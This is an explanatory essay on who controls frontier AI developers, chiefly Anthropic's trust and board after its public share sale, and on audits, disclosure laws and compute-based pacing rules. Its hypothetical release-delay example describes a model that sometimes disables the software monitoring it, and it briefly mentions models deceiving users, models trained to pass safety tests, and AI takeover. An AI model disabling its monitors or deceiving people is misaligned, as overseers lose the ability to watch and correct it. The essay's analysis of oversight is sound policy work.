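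Under the last arrangement, a removal over misconduct does not need the committee's consent, and if the committee refuses its consent, it can pass the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust therefore formally fills four seats but can choose freely for only three, one short of a majority.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the founders' 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic sells more shares. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. Such a disagreement would give public investors real influence over three board seats.

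Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of its board seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on a committee that can limit the trust's power.

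Power at Anthropic will shift away from the founders when most of them have left and their special share lapses. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. But the most dangerous years of AI development may come while the founders are still dominant.

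### Whether investors can abolish the trust

In 2023, investors in Anthropic could override the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's drafters for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for investors and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Under an earlier charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one voting route required, among other things, separate majorities of the founders' shares and of the shares sold in an early funding round.

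By early October 2026, the charter no longer contained the override. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of shareholders. Any way to bypass the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic did not publish until later that month, with its prospectus.

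Since the share sale, outside investors almost certainly cannot remove the trust through an ordinary shareholder vote. The founders alone hold a majority of the votes, while Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company, have no general vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On this reading, insiders now hold much of the power that the failsafe once gave to investors.

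Investors may still have a say in whether the trust is abolished if the supermajority rule leaves out the founders' special share, as the trust agreement does when it measures which shareholders are large enough to sue. But abolition would need agreement among a very large group of shareholders, so the threat of it should rarely influence a trustee's decision about one model.

Investors also have little chance of enforcing the trust. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that, under the agreement, outside shareholders can go to court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a holding would cost roughly $100 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders can also sue, but none of them is an obvious candidate to sue trustees who let the founders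 do as they like. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* had already pointed out that shareholders have a reason to sue trustees who damage profits, but not trustees who permit something profitable and unsafe.

### Who could delay a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in late September. In the last week of tests, the safety staff find that the model sometimes disables the software that monitors it, and they ask for two more months. The delay would lose the company $1.2 billion in revenue, based on the invented cost from the earlier example of computing bills.

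Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough. They can delay a release without anyone else's agreement. Shareholders might sell their shares in protest, but they could not force a launch, and a lawsuit would be hard to win because of the business judgment rule and the company's public purpose.

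Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if the two officials' case for launching relies heavily on the argument that rivals already sell models with the same fault, so Anthropic's adds little danger. That requirement does not apply if the officials argue that Anthropic's own safeguards are enough. An executive who expected the trustees to object would therefore have a reason to rely on the safeguards argument instead.

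The directors could still step in. If the three whom the trust alone elects want to wait and the three whom shareholders elect want to launch, the seventh director decides. If that director votes to launch, the trustees would have to find a replacement and either persuade a committee, which the founders are expected to control, or win a vote of employee shareholders. The model would probably be on sale before they managed either. If the seventh director votes to wait, the board can order the chief executive to hold the launch, and the founders cannot simply replace the trust's nominee.

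This deciding vote may not have existed in October 2026. Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, held three of the trust's four seats, and the other was empty. According to loops, the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break ties on the board. If that rule still applied, the chief executive could have launched the model after a three-to-three split.

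| Who | Power over the launch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the safeguards are adequate | Need approval if they rely heavily on the risks from rivals' models |
| Board | Can overrule them by majority vote | May split evenly and depend on the seventh director |
| Trust | Can reject a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' risks; can replace three directors freely | Has no say in daily management |
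| Founders | Elect three directors; expected to control the nominating committee | Cannot remove the three directors whom the trust elects alone |
| Employees | May decide a dispute over the seventh director | Have no vote on the launch itself |
| Outside shareholders | Can sell their shares or, if they own enough, sue | Cannot outvote the founders |

Anthropic's trust can block the risk reports that need its approval, but otherwise the trustees influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to make the effort to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust's power more broadly, as the ability to stop company decisions.

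OpenAI can stop a launch in fewer steps. An internal group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or somebody he designates decides whether it is safe enough to launch. The Foundation's safety committee can then stop the launch without winning a vote of the company's board or replacing a director. For this decision, OpenAI's structure looks stronger, even though its nonprofit board lost in 2023. The committee's members would still need to hear about the fault in time and be willing to face opposition from the same employees.

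### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a company with social aims slides back towards maximising profit. Their explanation starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder offers $110 a share because it plans to skip the safety tests. A shareholder with a few hundred shares might prefer the careful company but take the extra $10 a share, knowing that such a small holding will not decide the outcome. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this cut the tests themselves to keep the share price up and their jobs safe.

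Anthropic and OpenAI have taken control away from ordinary shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that pressure for profit can still come from employees and suppliers. AI developers depend on a small number of skilled researchers and a few suppliers of computing, and they have given both groups large stakes in future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, do not need votes, because the company cannot operate if the researchers resign or the supplier withdraws. On this view, Altman returned to OpenAI because employees and a supplier who wanted the company to keep growing had power over the board, even though it was protected from shareholders.

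Much of what has happened since fits the prediction. OpenAI replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training although the trust was already in place. But the trustees may have agreed with the reasons for that change, and a theory that counts every loosened promise as drift is hard to disprove. In at least one case, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the financial interests of staff and suppliers did not determine the decision.

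Anthropic's founders hold a stronger defence against a takeover than was known when the chapter was written. A bidder who bought every public share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. But this protects the mission only as far as the founders share it, and they are the largest superstakeholders. Their promise to give away most of their wealth should help, as should the trustees' lack of a financial interest in the outcome. Employees, who have the casting vote in a dispute over the seventh director, are a more doubtful safeguard because a delayed launch could cost each of them a good deal of money. But they include the safety researchers, who know most about what might go wrong.

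Foundations control many large companies in Europe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports research that these companies do fairly well financially and seem socially valuable. They are better at resisting short-term profit when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers. OpenAI's overlapping boards lack that distance. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but their one-year terms may leave them less attached to the role than a foundation director who sees the company as a lifelong responsibility.

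### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that "guardians", their term for people appointed to protect a company's mission, can harm both the investors and the mission by being too bold, though the usual worry is that they will be too weak. Guardians answer to nobody, and the company cannot reward them for serving a goal like benefiting humanity well, because that goal has no agreed measure.

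Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it kept control of operations and finance but agreed to a separate board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had tried to prevent.

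Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the company at risk by dismissing Altman, and he returned with more allies on the board. Several of the most safety-minded researchers later left, some to found competitors. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Fried said that overall safety seemed to have suffered. He also doubts that the 2025 restructuring constrains OpenAI's guardians any more than the old rules constrained the directors in 2023.

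Two cases cannot establish how often guardians fail. In both, the guardians may have lost because their opponents controlled something they needed: Unilever ran the operations of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff could quit. The same legal powers might have worked if the 2023 directors had explained themselves well and gained the researchers' support first. It is also unclear whether researchers who leave to start a more careful company have made the world less safe. Readers may also want to consider that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

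The trust's defenders can point out that Anthropic's design is more cautious. Its trustees mostly choose directors and leave management to them, so the trustees are less likely to start a sudden public fight. The drafters called the trust a "modest experiment" and included the failsafe because they expected to make mistakes. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangements were among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called them a gamble on the character of the people chosen.

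Fried and Reiter think the failsafe helps to explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. They accept the drawback that guardians whom investors can dismiss are more likely to do too little. The share sale has probably made it harder for investors to use the failsafe without the founders. This protects the trustees from investors but leaves them more exposed to the founders, whose judgment they are supposed to check.

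Fried and Reiter's most important objection is that if one developer gives up a profitable release for its mission, a developer without guardians can take the business. This would be true even if every guardian were wise. They doubt that many companies will choose such a structure voluntarily, so they advise governments not to rely on it.

### Safety committees and executive pay

One proposal is a law that would require every leading developer to form a safety committee on its board. Delaware law already gives boards some reason to monitor safety. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sued its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who never discussed the safety of its models would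 risk a similar lawsuit.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have such committees, so the law would mainly affect their competitors. The law's value would depend on the committee's powers. OpenAI's can halt a launch, while Anthropic's safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee the safety and security of models. A committee that only receives reports depends on managers to describe their own problems. The law could require the committee to have its own technical staff, direct access to test results and the power to stop a release until it has reviewed them. Little evidence exists so far about how such committees behave under pressure. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public explanation came from its head of safety systems, so the decision does not show that the committee would have overruled Altman.

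Sharma suggests three tests for any board. It should write down who can pause a release and who can override the pause, ask the finance chief to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, and decide what happens to managers who ignore a safeguard. Anthropic would pass the second test easily. If a delay cost $600 million a month, an invented figure, 90 days would cost $1.8 billion, under 1% of what Anthropic had available after the share sale. The first test is harder, because Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring a disputed release to go to the board.

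Boards could also change how they pay executives, for example by adding a bonus for safety. But executives at these companies usually own so many shares that a bonus would hardly matter. Suppose an executive holds $500 million of shares and plans to sell them soon. If delaying a launch would lower the share price by 4% for a few months, the executive would lose $20 million by delaying the launch, and a $5 million safety bonus would not make up for that.

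A longer holding period would do more to encourage testing. An executive who could not sell for five years would lose money from a later accident but not from the temporary fall in the share price. In the background example, the tests cut the risk of an accident from 8% to 1%. If an accident would halve the share price, the tests would save the executive $17.5 million on average (7% of $250 million). The executive would therefore prefer to test, rather than launch as they would if they could sell at once.

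A board could go further and cancel executives' shares after any serious accident, including one that hurts outsiders without lowering the share price. The rule would need a definition of a serious accident that executives could not dispute, and an outsider to apply it, because executives would have a strong reason to hide accidents. Bonuses for good scores on safety tests have a similar flaw, since managers can have models trained specifically to pass the tests. Pay reform, like the windfall clause, would do little about motives other than money.

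## Audits, disclosure and speed limits that bind every developer

A board that gives up a profitable release for safety may simply lose customers to a rival. Under a rule that binds every developer, the rival has to hold back too, so three months of testing costs a developer little beyond the tests themselves and some delayed revenue.

Companies can pledge the same restraint as a rule would require, but each can gain by breaking the pledge while the others keep it. In Gan's main example, all three developers would welcome a rule but have a reason to break a pledge if a month of delay by all of them would cut the hazard by between 0.25% and 8.25%.

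### What one cautious developer achieves

Gan calculated what happens if one of the three developers limits its capability research and the other two respond in their own interest. At the start, each developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' share if only one developer adopts it | Chance of catastrophe, one developer | Chance of catastrophe, all three |
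|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer limiting its speed alone achieves 27% to 30% of what the same limit achieves when it binds every developer. Its rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor out of contention, each already has a better chance of winning the prize and gains less from extra speed. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the companies' value, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up.

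Restraint by one company still lowers the danger by 18 percentage points, as the first row shows. But by Gan's formulas, that company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%.

### Requiring more safety work, or publishing everything

Developers can keep racing even under a rule that binds all of them. In Gan's model, a law requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

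The developers offset part of the safety gain by going faster. When safety research goes well, another month of delay prevents less harm, so they delay less. In a related calculation, Gan assumed that safety research was 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

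The model may exaggerate this. When 25% of their computing goes to safety, the racing developers put the other 75% into capability research and leave none for serving customers. They lose no money by doing so because Gan leaves out revenue, but real companies have computing bills to pay and could not do the same.

Gan found one policy besides a common rule that stops the race in the model, under which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry, so each weighs the shared danger against the shared benefit as the industry would. They slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

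Full disclosure would be hard to reproduce outside the theoretical model. A company that published a month late would have a month's head start, and one that kept its best ideas private could still win. Foreign rivals would also read everything. Nobody could easily prove that a company had published all it knew, and detailed instructions for building powerful AI systems would help criminals as well as competitors.

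### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team should make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the results.

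The Accord's wording commits the companies to little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and that "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards. Connor Martin, who wrote it, used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, and the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord sets no penalties, does not require anyone to publish the audits, and does not address how fast the companies may develop AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

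The Accord originally had no dates either. The White House published a timetable on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets it out. The timetable lists SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models; an outside auditor under contract; a public plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
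| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those safeguards; if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The auditors have no deadline. They also start a month before the minimum standards are due from the companies, so at first they may have little to audit against. The board committees will make the least difference at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have them.

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company remains free to choose how much computing to put into capability research and gains as much as before from arriving early. The Accord's text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. That would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own speed. Gan's argument seems right, though Gan accepts that the audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work.

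In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves questions open.

An audit could also reduce risk in ways the model leaves out. A developer that releases an AI system after an auditor's written warning would look careless to a jury, so an audit raises the share of the harm the developer can expect to pay for. In the background example, the developer expected to pay for a quarter of the harm and would run the tests only if it expected to pay for more than 71%. One damning report might raise its expected share above that threshold, but a vague one would not. Published audits would also help customers, who can hardly tell which developer is safer. The Accord lets the companies keep the results private, which gives up much of this benefit.

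Auditors need something definite to check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar point in criticising OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint reads like a list of duties, but its audits and risk evaluations depend on earlier steps that it does not mention.

### Laws already in force

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that go beyond pledges. These laws apply to any company that does business there and exceeds a certain size or level of computing, so they work partly as common rules.

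| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Much the same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Similar | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it against theft |
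| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets the state's attorney general enforce safety frameworks that were previously only promises. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise never see. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

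New York's legislature originally went further and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

The EU requires more. A developer must reduce the risks it finds as well as describe them, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU's fines are also much larger. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $1.2 billion. In the earlier worked example, a month's delay cost a developer $600 million, so California's $1 million fine is equivalent to about 72 minutes of delay.

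A small fine can be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little, but it will not make the company hold back a model. None of the three laws limits the speed of AI development. All three use computing thresholds, which will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

### Proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not deploy those models without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month. That is far below $600 million, so the ban on deployment matters more than the fine. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill lapses in January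 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than legislation already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would revise it.

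The court requirement is the weakest part of Anthropic's approach. The government would have to prove that a catastrophe was close, using evidence held mostly by the company, about a model that may not yet have harmed anyone. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to wait until it can show that its model is safe. Defenders of Anthropic's approach could answer that officials can abuse the power to refuse a licence, for instance to punish a company that has displeased the government, and that a court is a sensible check on this.

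### Whistleblowers

Auditors mostly see what the company chooses to show them. An employee may know that managers moved a launch forward and cut two weeks of tests, and the public record of how competition affects safety lacks this kind of information. But employees risk a lot by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. It ended the practice after journalists exposed it.

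SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer on another team who hears about the dropped tests has less protection, because general California law covers people who report illegal acts, and skipping a test is often legal.

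Other laws fill some gaps in whistleblower protection. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company went public, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This protection would apply if Anthropic misled investors about its tests, but not if it said nothing about them.

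None of the AI laws described here pays whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. Adding a similar reward to SB 53 would achieve little at the current level of fines, since 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000 and the engineer in an earlier example held $3 million of shares. Protection from dismissal and a confidential way to report probably matter more. The authority receiving the reports also needs staff who can distinguish dangerous shortcuts from disputes between colleagues.

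### Limits on speed

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Pacing means influencing when developers reach a given level of capability, without necessarily stopping development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try it at some point, but says that nobody knows what it would mean in practice and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed.

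The simplest mechanism limits how much computing goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap and estimate that, starting in January 2027, it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Gan's formulas give a similar order of magnitude, with the takeoff period lengthening from 18 months to about 25 if all three developers cut capability research from 50% to 15%. The chance of catastrophe would then be between 52% and 66%.

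Such a large cut delays progress so little partly because, in Gan's model, quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want to use that year to set up something more lasting. If a government would accept at most a twelve-month delay, Gan's best common rule is a 7.7% share, which gives a 47% chance of catastrophe.

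A second mechanism is a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would impose both a waiting period and a computing cap from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with over 10^25 operations. For a set time after a model's last training, these developers could test it, sell it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate their own frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

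Unlike a delayed launch, the waiting period lets the developer earn money from the model at once. It slows the feedback from one model to the next without leaving expensive computers idle. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI, and the company already uses a 14-day version. Two weeks would barely change Gan's 18 months, but a company that already has the procedure can lengthen the wait later.

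Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) what such rules would cover. Is the AI improving itself if an engineer uses a coding agent to tidy up a training programme, or if the agent runs the experiments and picks the best result? This is a fair objection to a ban on self-improvement. It has less force against a computing cap, where the only question is which budget the work belongs to, though companies would certainly argue about that.

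The third mechanism limits danger instead of speed. Before taking the next step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would forbid anything above a fixed cap. If the cap were a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and the assessors estimated 3%, the developer would have to add safeguards or wait. A rival that got its estimate below 1% first would move ahead, so the companies would be racing to make their models safe.

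That is the most attractive property of any proposal here, but it depends on the assessors. A developer with billions at stake would look for the assessor who gave the lowest estimate. The AI Futures Project estimates that this regime would still leave a 40% chance of catastrophe, which suggests that even its supporters expect it to have gaps.

### How compliance would be checked

Under any of these rules, a developer that secretly cheats gains a lead over rivals that comply. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost every other limit needs this verified reporting in place first. For example, a ban on using a new model for research has little effect if the company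 can run a copy on chips that nobody monitors.

Larsen and Dean give a hypothetical report in which a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 19% for serving customers, and 4% each for safeguards and other research, and leaves 7% idle. An auditor could compare such figures with electricity use and suppliers' bills. This check should work fairly well for Anthropic, which rents most of its computing from other companies, and less well for Google, which owns its data centres. Deciding what counts as capability research would be harder than counting chips. As with a safety subsidy, a company could relabel much of its product development as safety work.

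### Rivals abroad

President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May 2026 because he disliked an early version of an order on AI testing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, and he did not want to endanger that lead, according to Fortune (2026). The order he eventually signed asked companies to cooperate voluntarily.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which train partly on American models' answers and could steal only models that already exist. Whether this would keep American developers ahead depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and an American rule delays American developers by twelve months. If having less to copy delays the Chinese developer by six months, it still finishes two months after the Americans, but if the delay is only two months,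 it finishes two months before them.

The objection is therefore strong against a long one-sided slowdown but much weaker against a short one. It hardly applies to audits, incident reports or whistleblower protection, which delay developers by days rather than months. It also weakens as the technology becomes more dangerous, because in Gan's model a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them, whichever country wins. A long slowdown would need an agreement with China. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways for each country to check the other's compliance. Its scenario takes place after a "warning shot", presumably because neither government would sign an agreement before one.

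### Antitrust law and the interests of large companies

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably reduce competition. If three developers privately agreed to release models more slowly, they would look much like a cartel holding back supply, whatever their motives. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to waive these restrictions for work on safety. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks companies could read Trump's signature on the Accord as a hint that federal enforcers would leave them alone. That hint would offer little protection, because states and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases.

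Gan notes that courts and officials judge shared technical standards case by case, and suggests keeping agreements on safety and pace strictly separate from any on prices or output. The antitrust objection to private deals on speed is sound, which is another reason to prefer a law to a pledge. If Congress sets the limit, the objection mostly disappears, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other.

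However, a law can serve the companies' interests too well. Gan's common rule maximizes the three developers' total earnings, and any industry would like the government to enforce such a rule. A cap at the same percentage for everyone also protects the developer with the most computing, because a smaller rival could no longer catch up by putting more of its budget into research. Compliance costs favor larger companies too. A $20 million audit is 0.05% of OpenAI's yearly revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year. California, New York and the drafters of SB 27 deal with this by exempting smaller companies, which is reasonable as long as those companies cannot build the most dangerous models.

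The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses an industry-backed body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly. It could also end up writing the rules its largest members want, depending largely on who appoints its board and whether the government can overrule it.

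### Who pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck a sample of the readings. Among these factories, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, and pollution fell too.

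AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings, which a second visit can confirm, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. Few people are qualified to audit a leading model, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. All three changes from Gujarat could still apply to the Accord's auditors. The cost would be trivial for the developers, who would have little excuse for refusing.

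### Benefits that arrive later

If more capable AI would cure diseases, every month of delay means more deaths. Whether a delay is worth that loss depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe. If a year's delay would lower that chance from 75% to 47%, it seems worthwhile. If the chance at full speed is below 10%, a delay can remove far less danger, and the loss of useful products might outweigh the benefit.

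A cap on research computing delays fewer benefits than a pause would. In one of Larsen and Dean's illustrations, cutting capability research from 64% to 19% of a company's computing raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for the next model but could use far more of the current one, perhaps at a lower price. The company could also keep earning money from the computing it has already ordered. Developers with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments would find a cap much easier to accept than leaving their machines idle.
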